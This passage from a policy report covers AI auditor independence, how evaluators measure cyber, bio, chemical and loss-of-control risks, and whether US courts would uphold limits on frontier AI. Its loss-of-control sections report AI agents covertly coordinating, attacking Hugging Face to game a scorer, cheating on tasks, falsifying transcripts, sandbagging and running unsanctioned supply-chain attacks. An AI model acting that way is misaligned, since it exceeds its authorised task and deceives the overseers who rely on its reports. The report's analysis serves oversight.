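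Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would do most of this work. A separate board would be harder for a single administration to control, but it would take time to set up and could have a weaker constitutional position. Congress could give the work to the Under Secretary first and move it to a board later.

The paper also recommends barring lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit, keeping a public register of conflicts of interest, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for lenient terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and other evaluators founded in December 2025, has begun to write standard terms. Its AEF-1 standard bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

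The Associated Press reports that AVERI supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Some of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that would carry out or insure these audits, so they stand to benefit if the market grows. The paper also calls for someone to oversee the auditors, which makes this conflict of interest less worrying.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI evaluator would have very few clients. Suppose an IVO has n clients that pay equal fees and has no other income. A strict report would cost it one client, or 1/n of its revenue. A false report would cost it everything if the government found out and revoked its license. If q is the probability of getting caught, then leniency pays whenever

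q < 1/n

For an evaluator with 20 clients, a 5 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make leniency unprofitable. With two clients the chance has to be 50 percent, and with one client the government would have to catch every false report. This assumes that the evaluator cares only about money and that a strict report always loses the client, so the real percentages should be lower. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because individual partners may depend on one client even when the firm doesn't. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for example, got less than 1 percent of its worldwide revenue from Enron.

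Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. If about five developers need an IVO, one that earned equal fees from all five would still get 20 percent of its assessment income from each. It could lower that share by also working for smaller AI companies or other industries. Selling consulting to the same five developers would recreate the conflict of interest that Andersen had when it sold consulting to companies it audited.

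Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees often can't sell theirs quickly because the company is still private. Banning everyone who owns shares might leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would let experts who disclose their shares take part in an audit but not lead it. Scarcity also makes rotation harder. With three IVOs, a developer would soon return to its first one, and each new team might need months to learn how the company works.

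The hardest problem may be that AI evaluation has no settled standard. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Two AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and paying them for agreeing with each other could teach them to give the conventional answer.

Evaluators can still check one another's raw work to see whether a test ran as described and whether the report left out a bad result. The government could also test evaluators on cases where it knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, officials could plant a dangerous flaw in a test model and give the model to every IVO to see which ones can find the flaw. It is harder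 to test whether an IVO would report a flaw when doing so hurts a paying client, because the flaw would have to be in that client's own model and the client would have to keep it secret.

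## Can evaluators measure the risks that would trigger a limit?

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest needs a test that can detect the danger a law describes. The dangers that could trigger the FRONTIER Act's emergency power include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators can measure hacking ability fairly directly, but they mostly have to infer the other risks from exam questions, small trials and past accidents.

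### Cyberattack

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range that the older version had failed to solve.

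AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A security company helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. AISI had planted a way into the earlier range but didn't in this one, so the models had to find their own route to administrative control of a fictional company's research systems.

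On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

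Twelve successes in 12 attempts is strong evidence of a high success rate, even though 12 is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time. Three successes in 10 attempts is much weaker evidence, since it fits a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup mistake let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login credentials. The network had no real users or cloud services, and although it ran automated security software, no person or AI was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity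 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

Irregular, a private evaluator, found a less dramatic improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra raised the success rate from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite." Irregular's test can therefore still measure further improvement, while Zero Energy may be unable to.

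Tests can become too easy, which is a problem for a law that names a particular one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so officials watching for a gradual rise in scores would have had no warning. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks has also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. A legislature could avoid this problem by defining the ability that matters and letting officials replace the test.

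Published scores would at least help officials treat similar models alike. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes skeptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from the public, on a range of cyber benchmarks. A rule based on scores would apply to both models, however alarming each company's announcement was.

### Biological weapons

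*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

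Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which is some sign of a modest benefit. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

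The comparison with internet users fits the FRONTIER Act well, because the bill counts only help that isn't publicly available. The result is also good evidence against using written exams alone as a trigger. Frontier models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, but they didn't help many beginners complete the practical work.

However, the trial can't rule out that AI gives novices dangerous help. So few people finished that only a large effect would have stood out. By a rough calculation, AI would have had to raise the completion rate from 6.6 percent to at least 20 percent for a trial of this size to detect the change four times out of five. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, which would matter if many people were trying to make a weapon. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists or teams, and its models were more than a year old by December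 2026.

The British government's December 2025 summary was more worrying. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. Both accounts could be right, since a model might help with single procedures without getting a beginner through a whole project. But if a Secretary cited the British report to justify suspending a model, the developer could cite the other account in response.

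### Chemical weapons

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI, and the company Scale AI have developed DualChem, a new benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They answered about 50 percent correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

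The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question had a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find that pattern. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so answering one isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the result suggests that a model's ability to spot a risk is poor evidence that it will refuse to help.

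A score of 67 percent is hard to convert into a level of danger. If a project needed ten such answers and the errors were independent, a person relying on the best model would get all ten right about 2 percent of the time. But a person could check the answers elsewhere or ask again, and a trained chemist would catch many of the errors. FedScoop's account gives no score for novices who had only a search engine, which is the comparison the FRONTIER Act would need. CAISI could test such a group on the same questions, though this would still measure knowledge and not laboratory work.

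Scale kept the DualChem questions private, which makes the scores more trustworthy, but a developer facing an order based on those scores would presumably demand to see the questions its model had failed.

### Loss of control

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents acting far outside their instructions. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, ExploitGym. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them started looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

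The agents seem to have attacked the site mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had found a universal cheat within four hours. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers. METR believes that OpenAI had never built that check, in which case the cheat would have worked without the attack. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, but at least one refused.

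This is strong evidence that current models can coordinate and ignore the limits of a task under some conditions. It is much weaker evidence about how often they would do so in ordinary use, where fewer tasks are impossible and fewer agents run side by side. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction that one incident can't confirm.

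Evaluators can measure how often a model takes a forbidden action in a simulation. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Another team could repeat this test on the next model and see whether the rate had fallen. But the people who design a simulation also decide how tempting to make the forbidden action, so the rate may not hold in other settings.

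### How cheating changes a score

METR estimates a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures, and over 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

The high figure is about 24 times the low one. Using METR's results and a stricter standard of 80 percent success, AISI calculates that the horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the choice of counting rule makes as much difference as 19 months of progress. If a law restricted models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under one rule and far above it under the other.

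Counting a run with cheating as a failure could understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't demonstrate. An evaluator could report both scores along with the rate of cheating, which is useful evidence about whether a model follows rules. Cheating is common, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

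Scores also depend on how much computing the evaluator uses. AISI limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A typical Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could end its tests early, so a legal trigger would need to set a minimum computing budget.

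### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would elsewhere. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the evaluator would underestimate the danger.

Agents can gather clues about who is running them. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This doesn't show that the agent behaved differently as a result. The Hugging Face agents are better evidence of that, because they changed their plans to suit a scorer they had imagined. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some small falsification.

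Evaluators can make tests more realistic or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test. They can also compare test results with records of the model's everyday work inside the company. These methods help, but none can guarantee that a model hasn't detected the test.

When a model recognizes a test, this casts much more doubt on results that suggest it is safe than on results that suggest it is dangerous. A model can't take over a defended network by pretending, so an evaluator who sees it succeed and has ruled out cheating can be confident that the ability is real. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may be holding back or need a larger budget. Test results are therefore better grounds for imposing a limit than for declaring a model safe.

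### Tests that cause harm

The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents and Claude models happened during tests, some of them misconfigured. Government testers have had the same problem. AISI disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident.

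A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities could therefore cause more accidents unless it also set rules for containing the tests. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. But an isolated network is less realistic and may be easier for a model to recognize as a test. Regulators could require strict isolation for hacking tests and rely more on records of everyday use to study a model's behavior.

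### What access evaluators need and get

| Question | Access needed | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How well can the model hack? | The model with safeguards off, and a large computing budget | AISI had both for the Astra models |
| Could someone undo a safeguard by retraining? | The weights, or permission to fine-tune | AISI tested this on open biology models |
| Why did agents misbehave? | Reasoning records, training history and staff | METR got about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, but earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
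| What does the model do inside the company? | Records of internal use | METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, by agreement |

The second row matters most for open models. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biology models was effective, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection. An evaluator who could only query the finished model would not have found this.

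OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators unusually deep access but restricted what they could examine and publish. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and excluded its planned fixes. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

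METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It also acknowledges that the investigators worried a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

METR wants future investigations to examine which training caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.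 The reader also wanted Congress to consider requiring this after serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have some of these powers at the largest developers.

A lack of time limits what evaluators can learn, even when a company cooperates fully. Twelve typical Zero Energy runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would take about eight days if done one after another and would cost roughly $2,000. They would fit within the 30-day review under Trump's executive order, but designing the range took five months. The biology trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, longer than both that review and the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order. The government would therefore need to develop its tests long before a worrying model appeared.

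Results can also go out of date quickly. The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the older one's success rate on The Last Ones without a new product launch. If a law required testing only once, before release, evaluators would miss improvements like this. They would need to test again after substantial further training.

### Which triggers could rest on a test?

A cyber trigger could rely largely on existing tests. It could apply, for example, if a model took over a defended network in most of its test runs with the safeguards off. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards work before releasing the model. Evaluators can measure safeguards too, at least roughly. DSIT reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still got past the protections of every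 system they tested, so the rule would have to set a minimum effort needed to bypass the safeguards rather than require perfect protection.

The Secretary would still need to judge whether a network takeover could lead to harm that meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The answer depends on which real networks are vulnerable, how quickly defenders would respond and who could get the model.

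For loss of control, the most reliable trigger would be an event, such as a model leaving its test environment or attacking an outside system, because investigators can establish whether it happened. If a model has not yet done anything similar, a prediction that it will escape would rest mostly on judgment.

A biological or chemical trigger would rest on judgment too. DualChem or a biology exam could identify models that deserve a closer look, but neither shows how much a model would help a real attacker. Nuclear and radiological risks add another difficulty because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Officials may still be right to act on incomplete evidence when the possible harm is very large, but the developer could bring its own experts to court to dispute the government's.

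## Would these limits survive in court?

Courts would probably uphold a carefully written limit on frontier AI, but some versions would be at serious risk of being struck down. No federal statute restricts training or release, so no court has ruled on one, and both sides would have to argue from cases about encryption, coal mines and horse racing.

Congress would rely mainly on its power over interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because all such growing combined could affect the national market. A company that trains a model on 100,000 chips and uses it only internally would have a much weaker case against federal limits than those patients had.

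### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment protects expression much more strongly than conduct. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. If a law targets what something does and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Much of a lawsuit over AI limits would be about which test applies.

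The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that his source code was expression, because programmers read code to exchange ideas, and that the license rule was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the Ninth Circuit never issued a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it called for intermediate scrutiny because code also makes a computer do something.

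Model weights fit these cases poorly, since a programmer can read source code but not billions of numbers. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work and publish them to share their results. This argument is stronger for a university releasing a small model than for a company releasing a product. No court has decided whether weights are speech.

A ban on publishing weights would still be the riskiest limit to defend, because it stops publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could not stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He noted that the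 Atomic Energy Act specifically authorized such injunctions, while no statute had authorized the one sought against the newspapers. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

Like the bomb article, weights can't be recalled once they are published, which helps the government. But an order would be hard to justify if equally capable weights were already online. Courts might also look at procedure. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires a film censor to get a prompt decision from a judge and to carry the burden of proof. If a court treated weights like films, Anthropic's draft bill would probably hold up well because a judge would rule before any suspension. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

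Limits on training are more likely to survive because running arithmetic on chips communicates nothing. A developer's best reply is *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. A compute cap would also burden a few companies' means of producing text. However, Minnesota's tax singled out the press, while a cap would apply because of what a model can do, regardless of what it writes. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore where customers were engaging in prostitution, even though this also stopped the sale of books. A rule on internal use would be at least as easy to defend as a limit on training when the model is writing code and running experiments for its owner.

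Paid access falls in between, because customers receive text. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a suit from the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no appeals ruling. The users' right could matter more than the company's. Suspending a whole model cuts off millions of people who ask about politics or medicine in order to stop a few who want attack code, so a court might prefer a narrower order.

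The government's best recent precedent is the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would shut the app down in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. They accepted Congress's concern about China collecting data on 170 million Americans without relying on the government's classified evidence. An AI law aimed at preventing cyberattacks or a model's escape could get similar treatment, but the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and foreign control was central to it. A law aimed at a model's persuasiveness or political bias would probably face strict scrutiny.

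Disclosure rules raise a different problem, because the First Amendment also limits forced speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as extremism and disinformation. Developers could make the same argument against a requirement to publish risk reports. It seems weaker there, since a report on whether a model can help someone make a virus is closer to product safety data than to a political opinion.

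### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its power to make laws. In practice, it only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a system in which the Federal Communications Commission decides how much phone companies must pay to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. The law asks for "sufficient" funding, and the majority read this as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

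The test could become stricter, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a law on refrigerants in a case that could have modified or replaced the test, as reported in Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. Declining a case doesn't mean the Court endorses the law.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would easily pass the current test. It specifies a kind of model, a number of casualties and the incidents that count. It also resembles a power the Court unanimously upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991). That power let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety," and people could go to prison for making the banned drug.

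The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle for presidents who rely on old statutes. The doctrine requires an agency to point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the 1977 emergency-powers law, IEEPA, doesn't authorize tariffs. President Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation," which are 16 words apart in the statute.

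Six justices agreed on that result, but only three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, based it partly on the major questions doctrine. Those three also wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the "no exception" rule doesn't have a majority.

The tariff ruling would give a developer limited help, because the Court treated tariffs as different in kind from the powers IEEPA lists, which include the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. An order barring foreign customers from a model would fit those words much better than a tax does. A developer could still cite the three justices' point that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost 50 years. It could make a similar argument about the June 2026 suspension, since the government was not known to have used export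 controls that way before.

A specific statute avoids most of these arguments because Congress has already settled the question of authority. It also affects how judges view the president's power. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Jackson's influential concurrence said that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would therefore have the strongest legal footing, while a president who bypassed the act's exclusivity clause would have the weakest.

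But judges interpret even a specific statute. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law merely because it is reasonable. A judge, not the Secretary of Commerce, would ultimately decide whether an "imminent" risk has to be about to happen. A judge who ruled that it does could overturn an order during an emergency.

### Can a private evaluator hold public power?

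The Supreme Court is more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for everyone else. The Court objected especially that companies could regulate their own competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law because the private boards now only assisted a federal commission. *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025) sums up the resulting rule: a private body may use government power only if it "functions subordinately" to an agency that has authority over it.

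Judges are now arguing about how this applies to horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then let the FTC change the rules, and three appeals courts have since accepted the law's rulemaking provisions, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

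The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches and levy fines, and the FTC mostly gets involved afterwards. Chief Judge Sutton of the Sixth Circuit upheld this arrangement in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could use its power over the rules to rein in enforcement. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit again held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional, even after reconsidering them in light of *Consumers' Research*, where a private administrator had only helped the agency, which stayed in control. By July, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to step in.

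The FRONTIER Act's IVOs are on the safer side of this line. An IVO can refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, but the referral doesn't restrict anyone, and the Secretary can ignore it. The IVO can't impose fines, since the Attorney General or a state attorney general has to sue for them. The government could also take away the IVO's license. FBT Gibbons notes that the Fifth Circuit cared about this kind of control: the Securities and Exchange Commission can deregister the private body that polices stockbrokers, but the FTC can't deregister the racing Authority.

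The IVO's right to demand records and interviews is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it somewhat resembles the racing Authority's power to investigate. The government would answer that an IVO can't compel access itself. If a developer refuses, a public official has to go to court.

A veto would be much harder to defend, because if a developer couldn't release a model until its IVO agreed, a private firm would be making the final decision. Review months later might not cure that. Congress could reduce the risk by making the IVO's decision a recommendation that takes effect only if the Under Secretary adopts it. The Fifth Circuit itself accepted a similar arrangement in *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), when it upheld a rule requiring private actuaries to certify states' Medicaid payment rates before federal officials approved them.

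Where a developer sues could matter a lot until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement. Challenges to emergency orders would have to be filed in Washington, D.C., but that requirement doesn't cover challenges to the rules on IVOs. A developer based in Texas, such as SpaceX, could challenge those rules in the Fifth Circuit, the court most hostile to private enforcement.

### Could an AI agency be independent of the president?

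Some supporters of regulation want an agency whose leaders the president can't fire for making an unwelcome decision. The Supreme Court made that very difficult in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. It ruled six to three that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in court. An AI regulator would do at least some of these things. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency couldn't claim.

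This wouldn't invalidate the limits themselves, but a president could fire officials who enforced them. The FRONTIER Act avoids the legal problem by putting the power in an ordinary department. Its Under Secretary would probably be an "inferior officer," one who works under a Senate-confirmed superior, so the Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. *Slaughter* left open whether a president can fire such an officer directly. This may matter little in practice, since a president could tell the Secretary to fire the Under Secretary and fire the Secretary for refusing.

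Congress can still limit a president's influence through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation of a commission's members, or requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before the commission acts. A supermajority rule would be dangerous for an emergency stop because a few members could block the stop. The rule might work better if it applied only to lifting a restriction, when a few days' delay usually does less harm.

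The nonprofit overseer for AI auditors that Brundage and colleagues proposed would face similar trouble. It is modeled on the accounting oversight board, which the Supreme Court allowed to continue operating in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), though the Court removed some of its members' job protection. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone who holds significant federal power must be appointed as a federal officer, even at a private body. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in the case of the horseracing Authority. If the Supreme Court accepted it, foreign governments couldn't choose directors who could revoke an American auditor's accreditation under federal law.

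### Due process and compensation

Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes something valuable, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. But a mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary of the Interior had to answer within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that asks the Secretary to lift an order could wait 14 days.

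A more serious gap in the bill is that courts could review a provisional order only after a final one. A provisional order that expired without a final order might never get ordinary review, yet an executive could go to prison for willfully ignoring it. In *Touby*, the Court pointed out that a defendant could challenge the temporary drug ban at trial. The bill appears to rule out a similar challenge to a provisional order. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that allows the challenge as a defense in criminal cases.

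Fines raise fewer problems. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to sue for its penalties in a regular court, where a developer could ask for a jury. An agency that imposed similar fines through its own judges would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

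Developers could also claim that a limit takes their property, which would entitle them to compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Courts usually weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of government action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. A company that built a data center after years of public debate about AI limits would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen a pause. It would have a better claim against a permanent ban that made a finished $10 billion model worthless. Even then, the usual remedy is money, so the ban might stay in force even if the company won.

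Trade secrets also count as property under the Takings Clause, as the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). An IVO's confidential review of those secrets probably isn't a taking, but a rule forcing developers to publish their training methods might be.

### Three designs in court

If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, a temporary order on one model should have the best chance of surviving a challenge to the government's statutory authority. A judge could still block an individual order after finding that the Secretary ignored the evidence, or that the order was retaliation for criticizing the government, as a federal judge found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The bill lets a developer claim immediately that section 8 is unconstitutional, but it's unclear whether this includes a claim that a particular order is retaliation. Courts are reluctant to read a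 statute as blocking constitutional claims, so a developer might get an early hearing anyway.

Winning in court may not help much if the ruling comes after the order has expired. Trump began announcing the tariffs in early 2025, and the Supreme Court didn't rule against them until February 2026, a much longer wait than the 45 days the order would last.

A compute cap would be the easiest of the three to defend if Congress wrote the number into the statute. The number is clear, it applies to everyone, and it doesn't depend on what a model writes. Letting an agency adjust it each year adds some risk, which Congress could reduce by stating the purpose and limits of the adjustment. A president who tried to impose the same cap under the Defense Production Act or IEEPA would probably lose, because neither law clearly authorizes a general limit on private research.

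The ban on superintelligence may be too vague for a criminal law, a problem the other two mostly avoid. A criminal law must tell people what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury," because judges couldn't consistently decide which crimes those were. The Sanders and Casar test of exceeding human performance "across most domains" could be challenged on the same grounds, since an engineer could go to prison over a disagreement about which domains count.

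The ban might pass the nondelegation test and still fail the vagueness test. Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* criticizes courts for applying the vagueness test more strictly than the nondelegation test. It discusses a man charged with riding a dirt bike without a taillight on federal land. The Ninth Circuit upheld the government's power to write that rule and declined to apply a stricter nondelegation test to rules with criminal penalties. If other courts agree, a new AI department could fill in the ban's details. The ban would probably survive a vagueness challenge if the department issued clear rules in advance and only people who knowingly broke them faced prison. The bill's immediate pause is less vulnerable to that challenge because it uses a compute threshold. The "corporate death penalty" could also violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive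 fines if the government dissolved a large company over a minor violation.

| Design | Most serious challenge | Likely outcome | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
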